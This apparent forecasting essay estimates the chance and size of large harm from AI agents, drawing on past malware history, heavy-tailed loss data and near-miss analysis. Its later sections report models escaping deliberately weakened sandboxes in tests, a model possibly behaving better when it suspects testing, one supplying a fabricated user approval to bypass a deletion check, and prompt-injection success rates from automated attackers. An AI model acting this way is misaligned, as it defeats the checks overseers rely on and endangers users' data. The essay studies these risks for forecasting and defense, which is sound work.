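Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, used a phone company's billing records to explain why phone viruses had not yet caused an epidemic. A virus that sends itself by picture message can infect only phones with the operating system it was written for. If each infected phone reaches about ten others, and fewer than one in ten of those can run the virus, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average and the outbreak dies out. In their network, the threshold for a large outbreak was an operating system share of 9.5% of all phones, and Symbian, the most common smartphone system, had about 3%. They predicted that viruses would pose a serious threat once a system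 passed the threshold.

Skeptics had heard such warnings before, as the title of Techdirt's *After Five Years, Apparently The Mobile Virus Flood Is Really Coming This Time* (2009) suggests. Within a few years Android passed the 9.5% market share that Wang and colleagues had found an epidemic needs, but *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) still reported no real outbreak. That summer researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws that let a picture message run code on most Android phones, and no worm followed. Reaching that market share was not enough to cause an epidemic.

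### How many phones are infected?

*The Core of the Matter* (Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) reports the lowest infection rate, about 0.0009%. It searched three weeks of internet address lookups at a large US phone company for domains contacted by known phone malware, and found 3,492 infected devices out of 380,537,128.

The true share was probably higher. The total exceeds the US population, and the researchers couldn't link a phone's records from one day to the next, so they evidently counted the same phones on up to 21 days, at about 18 million phones a day. An infected phone that contacted the malware's operators on only one day could count once as infected and 20 times as clean.

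Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah (2015) examined fuller traffic records and security logs from a US carrier. They found that security threats affected 0.17% of devices, nearly 190 times the earlier figure, but they looked for a wider range of threats.

Google can scan Android devices directly. Fewer than 1% had a potentially harmful app in 2014, and the share then declined steadily, according to Google (2018). PhoneArena's *Google continues to improve the security and privacy of Android users* (2019) reports a share of 0.45% in 2018. There were more than two billion Android devices by then, so 0.45% was still at least nine million devices.

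The newest figures count apps rather than infected phones. Google (2026) says it kept 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of its store in 2025 and that its scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from other sources. The scanner now checks 350 billion apps a day, up from 50 billion in 2018, so part of any rise in detections would come from more scanning.

Phone malware did cause harm, but not through the predicted epidemic. In 2021 the banking malware FluBot spread by texting its victims' contacts, much as people had feared in 2004, but each new victim had to install an app from outside the official store. Singapore's police recorded losses of at least S$34 million (about US$25 million) in 2023 from scams that used phone malware. Losses forty times as large would reach $1 billion, so phone malware may have crossed that threshold without anyone adding up the total.

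Spyware has done severe harm to far fewer people, and a threshold in dollars largely misses this kind of harm. In 2019 attackers used Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, against about 1,400 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. The number is probably small partly because such attacks are expensive. A broker offers up to $7 million for a complete set of the flaws needed to break into an iPhone, according to the blogger lucavauda in *Failure got cheap*. Anyone who used such an attack on millions of phones would soon lose it, because Apple would notice and repair the flaws.

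### Macs and the market-share calculation

Macs had little malware in the 2000s, and a popular explanation was that there were too few of them to be worth attacking. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) used game theory to turn this explanation into a forecast.

Suppose that every Windows computer runs antivirus software that stops a share *a* of attacks, that no Mac does, and that all infected computers are worth the same. If Macs are a share *m* of all computers, a Windows attack succeeds on (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*) of the total and a Mac attack on *m*. Attackers should switch when

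*m* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*), or *m* > (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*)

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks, which gives 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

The attack came earlier than the model predicted. In April 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 700,000 Macs, when Macs made up about 11% of computers, according to Farrow (2012), in *Musings*. The journalist Andy Greenberg, in an article carried by MacSurfer, repeated the calculation with a detection rate of 93%, the worst result in a recent antivirus test. The threshold, the share of computers at which attackers should switch to Macs, fell to 6.5%, which Macs had passed years before. With the best result in the same test, 99.7%, it would have been 0.3%. The model's prediction was therefore too late or too early depending on which plausible detection rate was used.

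O'Donnell acknowledged that the model left out the effort of learning to attack a new system. That effort was considerable in 2012, because criminals could buy Windows malware ready-made but had to build their own tools for Macs, as a researcher explained in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*.

Attackers can now buy or rent Mac malware. Since 2023 criminals have rented out Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords and cryptocurrency from Macs, at prices starting around $1,000 a month. Mac malware is therefore no longer rare, but nobody has documented losses anywhere near $1 billion in a year.

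### Cars and implants

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway. They got in through the car's internet-connected entertainment system and disabled the accelerator. They could also find other vulnerable cars over the phone network. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

By the end of 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of a criminal remotely attacking a stranger's moving car. In 2010, a man who had lost his job at a car dealership in Austin, Texas, carried out a cruder remote attack. He disabled more than 100 customers' cars through a system the dealership had installed to immobilize cars when buyers missed payments. Thieves also use electronic tricks to steal cars, but they usually have to stand nearby.

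Researchers first reprogrammed an implanted defibrillator by radio in 2008, from a few centimeters away. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, and in 2019 it warned about flaws in Medtronic heart devices. Both times it knew of no patients harmed. This lack of known harm is weaker evidence than the lack of attacks on cars, because a death from an irregular heartbeat would not look like an attack, and few doctors would check for one.

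### Why working attacks go unused

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users escape harm although they choose weak passwords and ignore warnings. They argue that criminals attack people in bulk, so an attack has to pay on average, including all the people it fails on. Suppose a criminal attacks *N* people and takes an average of *g* from each, counting failures as zero. If banks stop a share *b* of the thefts and the whole campaign costs *C*, it is worthwhile only when

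*N* × *g* × (1 − *b*) > *C*

In Florêncio and Herley's example, someone uses their dog's name as the password for a bank account containing $100. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and automated searches can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on about one person in a million. If 100 criminals try this, they all break into the same accounts and must share the money. A criminal who attacks a million people can then expect to earn about one dollar, before costs.

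Choosing victims carefully would help attackers, but this is difficult when profitable victims are rare. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley considers an attack that would be profitable against one person in 10,000, by a criminal who needs one success in every 20 attempts. The criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it.

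Breaking in may not bring much money either. Herley cites a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals who already have a profitable attack also have little reason to develop another. Allodi and Massacci (2015) argue that this is why most software flaws remain unattacked. Roughly 1% of published flaws have known attacks, which is consistent with their argument.

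App stores make attacks on phones even less profitable. A malware author has to get an app past the store's checks and persuade many people to download it, and the store can then remove it. Lever and colleagues think the low infection rate they found supports this explanation. According to Google's *Android Security 2018 Year in Review*, 0.08% of Android devices that used only Google's store had a harmful app in 2018, compared with 0.68% of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. The store probably accounts for only part of this eightfold difference, since people who install apps from elsewhere may take other risks too.

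The rarity of attacks on cars and implants also fits the economic explanation, because crashing a stranger's car earns the attacker nothing. But Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want revenge, secrets or destruction. The man in Austin wanted revenge, and a government at war might want crashes, so low profits are little reassurance about the most dangerous attacks.

Profits can also change quickly. According to CircleID's *Importance of understanding attacker target selection* (2021), the Sobig.f virus combined viruses and spam in 2003, and few defenders noticed in time that attackers had begun hacking computers for money. Language models may bring a similar change by doing work that once required a person for each victim, such as looking for blackmail material. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) judged such attacks probably still too expensive, but noted that the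 price of a given level of model performance had fallen at least ninefold in three years. If checking each possible victim costs a tenth as much, an attack can be profitable even when profitable victims are ten times as rare.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Attacks may also have stayed rare because people took the early warnings seriously. After the Jeep demonstration, the phone network Sprint blocked the route into the cars within days. Hypponen's 2006 warning was conditional, and phones later got some of the protection he had asked for, such as built-in malware scanning, so a forecaster can't simply mark his prediction as wrong.

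Repairs don't fully explain why feared attacks stayed rare, because some flaws stayed open for years. In 2010 researchers took over a General Motors car remotely and told the company privately. GM took about five years to protect its cars fully, and no known attacker used the flaw in that time. The researchers' decision not to name the model publicly may have helped. Warnings also don't reliably prevent large harm. The first computer emergency response team was founded within weeks of the Morris worm, and in response to it, but the Code Red worm still spread almost thirteen years later.

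Ransbotham and Mitra measured the effect of publicity more directly in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, using two years of security alerts from 960 firms. When researchers announced a flaw publicly at once, attacks spread about 12 days sooner, but their volume was about 4% lower. Attackers and defenders both seem to have reacted faster, and the net benefit was small. All the firms were customers of a security company, so other firms may have fared worse.

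A base rate taken from these cases includes the effect of what defenders did, so it estimates the chance of large harm if defenders respond to AI agents about as well as they did to earlier platforms. A forecaster who expects a weaker response should raise the estimate.

### Four cases out of nine

It's important to fix the rule before counting, because otherwise it is tempting to bend it for each case. The rule here has three parts:

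- The platform eventually had at least a million users or machines.
- Its first notable incident or public demonstration of an attack came by the end of 2016, which gives each case about ten years to develop.
- Large harm has the same threshold as for the five earlier platforms ($1 billion in a year, or a major outage), and it has to come through the platform itself.

For cars, the last condition excludes the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover. That attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion, but it hit the company's own computers and stopped its factories.

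Under this rule, four of the nine technologies (44%) led to large harm: email, networked computers, connected devices and smart contracts. As far as anyone has documented, package registries, phones, Macs, cars and implants did not.

To see how uncertain this is, a forecaster can start by treating every base rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *k* of *n* cases led to large harm, the estimate becomes

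(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

For four of nine this is 5/11, or 45%. The uncertainty follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, which gives a 90% interval of 22% to 70%. Other reasonable rules give quite different answers:

| Rule | Cases with large harm | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated, at any time so far | 4 of 9 | 45% | 22–70% |
| Within five years of the first incident | 2 of 9 | 27% | 9–51% |
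| Within two years of the first incident | 0 of 9 | 9% | 1–26% |
| Losses of at least $10 billion in a year | 1 of 9 | 18% | 4–39% |
| Losses of at least $10 million in a year | 5 of 9 | 55% | 30–78% |
| Macs left out, package registries counted as large harm | 5 of 8 | 60% | 35–83% |

Only networked computers meet the $10 billion threshold, because of NotPetya. The $10 million threshold adds phones, because of the losses in Singapore. The last row applies if you regard Macs as ordinary personal computers and think attacks on package registries reached enough software to count as large harm. Both choices are defensible, and together they raise the estimate from 45% to 60%.

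The intervals are also too narrow because the formula treats the cases as independent. Email viruses and network worms mostly exploited Microsoft software in the same years. Counting them as one case gives three of eight and an estimate of 40%.

A bigger problem is how the cases got onto the list. People remember platforms that had disasters and forget those that had a few minor incidents. Suppose 30 platforms had early incidents and six of them, or 20%, led to large harm. If a forecaster remembers all six but only a quarter of the other 24, the list will contain six harmful cases and six harmless ones, and the base rate will look like 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

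The same correction applies to the nine real cases. The true ratio is unknown, but if a platform with large harm is three times as likely to be remembered as one without, the five harmless cases represent fifteen. The base rate then falls from four in nine to four in nineteen, or 21%, and the rate within five years falls from two in nine to two in nineteen, or 11%.

Forecasters can overlook harmful cases too. In 2011 a break-in led Sony to shut down its PlayStation Network, which had about 77 million accounts, for more than three weeks. Adding game consoles to the list would make the count five of ten.

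A better sample would come from a list made before the outcomes were known. For example, a forecaster could take every platform that speakers attacked at a large security conference in 2010 and look up what happened to each over the next ten years. Without such a sample, roughly 10% to 30% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of large harm within five years of a platform's first notable incident. The lower end adjusts for selective memory, and the upper end uses the nine cases without adjustment.

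## Can many small incidents tell us how bad the worst will be?

A base rate gives the chance of large harm but not its size. Forecasters would like to estimate the worst case from the several hundred reports of small agent incidents that researchers have collected. The number of incidents is a poor guide to the worst case. They can learn more from what stopped each incident from getting worse and from how unequal the losses are.

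### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, proposed a fixed ratio between small accidents and large ones. He concluded from work with about 1,500 organizations that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody, according to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. If the ratio applied to AI agents, 3,000 near misses would imply about ten serious incidents, and preventing half of the near misses would also prevent half of the serious incidents.

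Heinrich's ratio has done badly in tests. Onwuka (2020) reviews a study of Chilean industry that found the relationship statistically invalid in every sector, and work by Yorio and Moore on more than 25,000 US mining establishments, where the numbers didn't match Heinrich's. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* describes a critique by the safety writer Fred Manuele, who pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why.

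But Yorio and Moore also tested a weaker claim, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*. They asked whether near misses and minor injuries at a mine affect the number of later deaths there, and whether the effect shrinks as the incidents get milder. They found that both were true, although the second result depended on how they graded severity. So a mine with many minor injuries is more dangerous than a similar mine with few, but nobody can predict its deaths by multiplying its minor injuries by a constant.

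The main objection to the triangle is that small and large accidents often have different causes. Explosions come from faulty valves and ignored alarms, not from the wet floors and missing gloves that cause slips and cuts. BP's Texas City refinery had an unusually low injury rate in 2004, the year before an explosion there killed 15 people.

Agents could easily produce the same false comfort. Suppose a company records 300 agent incidents in a year, of which 290 are wrong answers to customers and 10 are attempts to delete live data. A better model then cuts the wrong answers by 80% but does nothing about the deletions. The total falls from 300 to 68, and the company's risk of losing its database is exactly what it was before. (These numbers are invented.)

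### How close was it?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats near misses differently. Since 1979 it has run a programme that asks, for each event at a nuclear plant, how likely it was to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed. In simplified form:

*chance of disaster = chance that the next safeguard fails × chance that the one after it then fails × …*

An event that scores high enough is called a precursor. For broken equipment, the threshold is an increase of one in a million in the chance of core damage. Analysts started with 165 event reports from 2024, set aside 141 and studied the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Nine of those were precursors, and an inspection found one more.

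In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup pumps started. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. An event at Watts Bar in May did not count as a precursor, although it sounds more alarming. An operator closed the wrong valve while the duplicate cooling system was out for maintenance, so neither system could work until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later.

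Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, which an analyst who only counted precursors would have missed. The average risk of those two was about 67 times that of the other 72.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, recommend the same method for cyber incidents. They give the example of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant. The 2011 tsunami hit both Daini and its neighbour Daiichi, which lost all power and melted down, but Daini happened to keep one outside power line. A database that lists only events above a minimum financial loss would leave out similar near misses in cybersecurity.

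Here is how the method might work for agents, with invented probabilities. The wholesaler's agent is clearing out old files and picks the live customer database by mistake. It turns out to have no permission to delete the database, so nothing happens. For the data to be lost for good, three more things would have had to go wrong:

- Someone had given the agent that permission by accident (5%).
- The deletion also removed the automatic backups (10%).
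- The separate offline copy was unusable (20%).

The chance of permanent loss was therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

A month later the agent does delete the database, along with the automatic backups, and the wholesaler restores everything from the offline copy before opening time. Only one safeguard was left, so the chance of permanent loss was 20%. Both events cost almost nothing, and an incident database might record each in one line. Yet the second carried 200 times the risk of permanent loss, so even a hundred events like the first would add up to only half its risk.

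Multiplying like this underestimates the risk if the safeguards share a weakness. A single login might open the database, the backups and the supposedly separate copy. If the accidental permission makes it 80% likely that the backups are lost with the database, and 50% likely that the copy is then lost too, the first near miss had a 2% chance of ending in permanent loss, 20 times the original estimate. PocketOS did lose its backups together with its database.

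Nuclear analysts also have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has such records for agents, and an attacker will look for the combination of safeguards that fails. Wheatley and colleagues think the exercise is worthwhile even if the answer is only right to the nearest factor of ten. I agree, because the two near misses above differ by much more than that.

### Why the largest loss grows so fast

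Precursor analysis works on one incident at a time. A forecaster can also look at the sizes of many incidents together. Losses from computer failures and attacks usually have a heavy tail, which means that a few very large events make up much of the total. The simplest description is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, call arguably the most popular model of this kind. If *m* is the smallest loss in the data and *α* is the tail exponent, then for any *x* above *m*

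chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

A low exponent means a heavy tail. With *α* = 0.7, losses above €1 million are only five times rarer than losses above €100,000. With *α* = 1.5, they are 32 times rarer.

Among *n* incidents, the expected number above *x* is *n* × (*m*/*x*)^*α*. The typical largest loss is roughly the size at which this number equals one:

typical largest loss = *m* × *n*^(1/*α*)

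Ten times as many incidents therefore make the typical largest loss 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times bigger when the exponent is 0.7. When it is 1.5, the largest loss grows only about 4.6 times. If the smallest loss is €10,000, the formula gives:

| Number of incidents | Typical largest loss, *α* = 0.7 | Typical largest loss, *α* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €7.2 million | €215,000 |
| 1,000 | €193 million | €1 million |
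| 10,000 | €5.2 billion | €4.6 million |

Ordinary incidents are similar in the two columns. Half of all losses are below about €27,000 with the lower exponent and about €16,000 with the higher one. But the largest of 1,000 losses would differ almost 200-fold between the columns, which a forecaster could hardly guess from the typical loss alone.

The whole set of losses is more informative. With 50 losses, a forecaster can estimate an exponent of 0.7 to within about 0.2, which is enough to rule out 1.5. Small incidents can therefore help predict large ones, as long as the same curve describes both. But the prediction is rough. With 1,000 incidents and an exponent of 0.7, the largest loss would fall between about €40 million and €13 billion nine times out of ten.

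At an exponent of 1 or below, the average loss is mathematically infinite. Real losses are finite, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, because there is only so much money in the world. In practice, the average of the losses so far never settles on a stable value, because each new huge loss raises it again. This is a problem for the formula exposure × incident rate × average severity, because an average taken from a few dozen early incidents will usually be far too low.

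Chen and Wang cite studies that put the exponent for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. Estimates for some other hazards are similar, including about 0.7 for some wind damage and 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

### Stolen records and alarming headlines

Some of the best data on incident sizes come from thefts and leaks of personal records. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 events, mainly in the US, from 2000 to November 2008. For events with about 70,000 or more lost records, they estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of events climbed steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the mix of small and large events stayed the same. An estimate of the exponent made in 2006 could therefore still have been right two years later.

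With an exponent this low, losses seem to get worse even when nothing changes. A longer record is more likely to include a very large loss, so if events occur at a steady rate, doubling the period multiplies the total loss by about 2.7. Maillart and Sornette suggest that this effect alone could make the internet look more and more dangerous.

Yearly totals can mislead for the same reason. The security company Symantec reported that the number of records exposed in breaches rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, note that one breach in that total later turned out to involve 3.1 million records rather than 200 million, which cuts the rise to 282%. They simulated breaches using a model with no trend in the number or size of breaches, and a jump of 282% still occurred in 17.6% of the year-to-year changes. They also found no upward trend in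 size or frequency in the real data, which covered 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015.

Later events made that result less reassuring. The largest breach in their data exposed 130 million records, and they estimated a 25.7% chance of a breach of at least 80 million in the next three years. Yahoo then revealed a breach that eventually came to three billion accounts, 23 times their largest. It had happened in 2013, during the period they studied, but was not yet public. Wheatley and colleagues, whose later data run to September 2017, found that this breach made up about a fifth of all the records lost, and that breaches by hackers were becoming larger and more frequent.

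The two studies used different samples, so they don't contradict each other directly. Edwards and colleagues were right that a large jump in one year is weak evidence of a trend. But a decade of data without a trend did not show how large the worst breach could be, or even how large the worst breach so far had been.

Edwards and colleagues also used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. It has a heavy tail too, but very large events eventually become much rarer than under a Pareto distribution. The two are hard to tell apart over the range of sizes in most datasets, so, as with adoption curves, forecasts that fit the data similarly well can differ enormously beyond that range.

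### From insurance claims to catastrophes

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) explicitly extrapolate from small events to catastrophes in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. In insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, they found more than 150 events that hit at least two organizations. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for the total loss. The estimated tail exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. This is close to the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette found for stolen records more than a decade earlier.

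They then extended the curve beyond the largest event in the claims, the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The curve implies that an event of that size should happen about every four years, one ten times as large every 28 years, and one a hundred times as large, which they value at about $200 billion, every 206 years. The last figure has a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the estimate. A log-normal curve fitted the claims at least as well, and it would make a $200 billion event even rarer.

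The historical record is a partial check. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published loss estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024, each of which hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The losses total about $356 billion, and four email worms (SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and ILOVEYOU) account for 61% of them. The worst years were 2003, with about $132 billion, and 2004, with $74 billion. About 82% of the losses came before 2005, and the most expensive event since 2008 was NotPetya, at $13 billion.

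Ten of the 24 events cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, for which Johansmeyer chose an estimate of $1 billion. That is one such event every two or three years, while the model predicts one every 28 years. Henderson and colleagues, who count nine, reply that most of them are old. Only three of the ten happened after 2004, and that rate is much closer to the model's. But with this reply they also concede that the curve changes over time, and a forecaster in 2026 can't know whether agents will bring back conditions more like those of 2003.

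Estimates of the early losses are doubtful. Those for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and Johansmeyer chose $38 billion. Many of the highest figures come from one company, Mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear, and Johansmeyer acknowledges that choosing among the estimates took a lot of judgment. If the figures Johansmeyer chose are right, email joins networked computers above the $10 billion threshold in the earlier list of nine platforms, and the estimated base rate for losses on that scale rises from 18% to 27%.

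Even with that uncertainty, losses from mass events have probably fallen, in line with the decline in large worms described earlier. But the record leaves out large losses at single companies, so it doesn't show that cyber losses as a whole have fallen. Johansmeyer finds it reassuring that natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, nearly as much as all 24 cyber catastrophes together. That comparison is fair for the past, but with an exponent near 0.7, the largest loss in 27 years is a poor predictor of the largest in the next 27.

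### Disasters that haven't happened yet

No cyber catastrophe on Johansmeyer's list reached $100 billion. The rule of three, used earlier for undiscovered flaws, gives an upper limit on how common such losses could still be. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* trials without the event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

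Twenty-seven years without a $100 billion event are therefore compatible with a rate of 3/27 a year, or one every nine years. Any estimate that such events happen centuries apart comes from the fitted curve, and their absence so far adds little support for it.

The rule is more useful when there are many trials. If an agent makes 10,000 payments without a serious error, the error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A bank that plans ten million such payments a year should still allow for up to 3,000 serious errors. The trials must also resemble the later use. If none of the 10,000 payments involved an invoice with hidden instructions, the clean record is no evidence of how the agent would handle such an attack.

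Fast growth weakens the evidence further. Suppose agents have never caused a certain kind of disaster, and next year people will use them three times as much as in all previous years combined. The limit for all the use so far is three disasters, so the limit for next year is nine, even if the agents stay as safe as they are now.

People tend to draw more comfort from a clean record than it justifies. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and people working in the space industry to judge a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded without trouble, some that a flaw nearly ruined it and it succeeded only by luck, and some that it failed. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky success as after the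 trouble-free one, and lower after the failure.

The way a near miss is described seems to affect whether people take precautions afterward. In later experiments with Cronin, people whose homes had come through earlier storms undamaged were less interested in flood insurance, unless the description included a sign of how close the damage had come. An incident report is more likely to prompt a repair if it describes the event as "one usable backup left" rather than "no data lost".

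### What to look for in a small incident

A forecaster should first find out what stopped a small incident, and whether that was a safeguard working as intended or a person who happened to look. The amount of damage is among the least useful things to know. The only important difference between the wholesaler's two deletions is what stopped them.

The next question is how much the agent could have reached. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches were about 20 times as big at organizations with ten times as many employees. They also inferred that once attackers are inside, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If an agent with access to five million customer records leaks 50 of them, the five million is the better guide to how many a repeat could expose. By contrast, an agent that gets stuck in a loop and uses up a fixed budget has already done about as much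 damage as that failure can do.

It also matters whether the same failure could happen in many places at once. The claims that Henderson and colleagues studied included four catastrophes (MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike), and each spread to many organizations through one shared product or supplier. A mistake in the wholesaler's own settings can hurt the wholesaler and its customers, but if the mistake is in the default settings of an agent that 10,000 firms use, a near miss at one firm is a warning for all of them.

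Public reports seldom include these details, so outsiders can score few known agent incidents this way. Developers and insurers could do it now, using their own logs and claims, and publish the scores without naming the firms.

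## Which features of AI agents make past software a good or a poor guide?

The starting estimate of 10% to 30% for large harm within five years comes from the record of email, phones, cars and other technologies. AI agents differ from these technologies in several ways, some of which suggest worse outcomes and some better. A forecaster can adjust exposure, the incident rate or severity for each difference, which is safer than raising or lowering the whole estimate by feel.

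### The software changes while people use it

A firm that connected an agent to its inbox in June 2026 may be using a much more capable model for the same job by December. An incident rate measured in the first months would then apply to a system the firm no longer uses.

The rate at which AI models break out of restricted environments can rise or fall quickly. Anthropic tests whether its models use passwords or files outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running programs, that it has deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so these figures don't show how often models escape in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models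 that it suspected it was being tested, so some of the fall may reflect better behavior only when it suspects a test.

Newer models can also be less secure. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded in 31% of cases against Kimi K3 and 50% against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the success rate fell from 33% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8% against its GPT-6 Astra.

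A clean record therefore goes out of date when the developer replaces the agent's model. Suppose a bank's agent has made 10,000 payments without a serious error, but its model was replaced 1,000 payments ago. By the rule of three, the new model's error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, ten times the limit that all 10,000 payments seem to give. The older payments are evidence about the new model only if there is reason to think that the two models behave alike.

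More capable models probably increase severity too, because people give them larger jobs. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. An early mistake in a job of that size could affect much of the work before anyone checked it.

### Prompt injection has no single patch

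Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. They can usually fix this weakness in ordinary software. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can make such attacks rarer and less damaging but may never prevent them as thoroughly as they can prevent SQL injection.

Attack success rates have fallen steeply in some tests. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent was operating a computer through its screen, according to VentureBeat. In September, Anthropic reported 0.07% for Fable 5.1 in a similar test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on a test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with all of Anthropic's safeguards on.

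In coding tests, the results got worse because the attackers improved. Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in February's test. By September, the security company Gray Swan had built two automated attackers for coding agents and tried both against Opus 5. The first succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, and the second, which had longer and more varied training, succeeded in 90.9%. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts, or 12.8% when Anthropic added a filter that looks for injected instructions. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, an advantage that real criminals would rarely have.

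The best evidence on the trend comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers varied the attacker and the target separately. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set 16 cooperating agents to search for hidden text that would make a target agent do something unrelated to its task. These are the shares of 100 scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 tries:

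| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: same model as the target | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 13% |

When the attacker improves along with the target, the attack success rate falls only to 13%, and with up to 320 tries it rises to 34%. Testing only with the oldest attacker would wrongly suggest that Google had solved the problem. Against three models whose weights anyone can download, the strongest attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios.

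These rates are higher than a business should expect. Google had turned off its models' usual protections. The unwanted actions were also often harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure, so a model trained to avoid harm was less likely to refuse them. But harmful requests can also look innocent. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard attacks with ones whose goals were close to the user's own task. In one set of tests against seven models, the standard attacks succeeded on the first try in at most 2.2% of cases, while attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong result succeeded in 3% to 16%. At the wholesaler, such an attack could change the delivery address on a genuine order.

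Developers can't count on training to close the gap either. They often collect successful attacks and retrain the model on them. In three of four comparisons described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, apparently because the collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. The test was small, with 19 successful attacks against 11, out of 40.

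The number of incidents also depends on how often attackers try. Google's monthly scans of billions of web pages found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw any sophisticated campaigns. The low number of confirmed victims may therefore be due more to a lack of serious attackers than to strong defenses, and it could rise quickly if attacks became profitable.

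### Accidents don't have to pay

Attacks on phones and cars stayed rare partly because they made attackers little money. Accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, don't depend on profit, so incident rates from those earlier platforms are likely to underestimate how often agents cause accidents.

Anthropic monitors its models' behavior inside the company and found that Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A separate safeguard blocked several of the other attempts. Even at this rate, millions of responses could include many incidents, though few would do any damage.

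Accidents lack some of the features that made the worst attacks so damaging. A mistaken deletion doesn't copy itself to the next firm, and no attacker has chosen the most valuable target. To forecast accidental harm, outages and industrial accidents would be a better reference class than computer worms. Their record suggests that incidents will be more frequent and, in most cases, less severe.

### A few vendors can fail or repair everything at once

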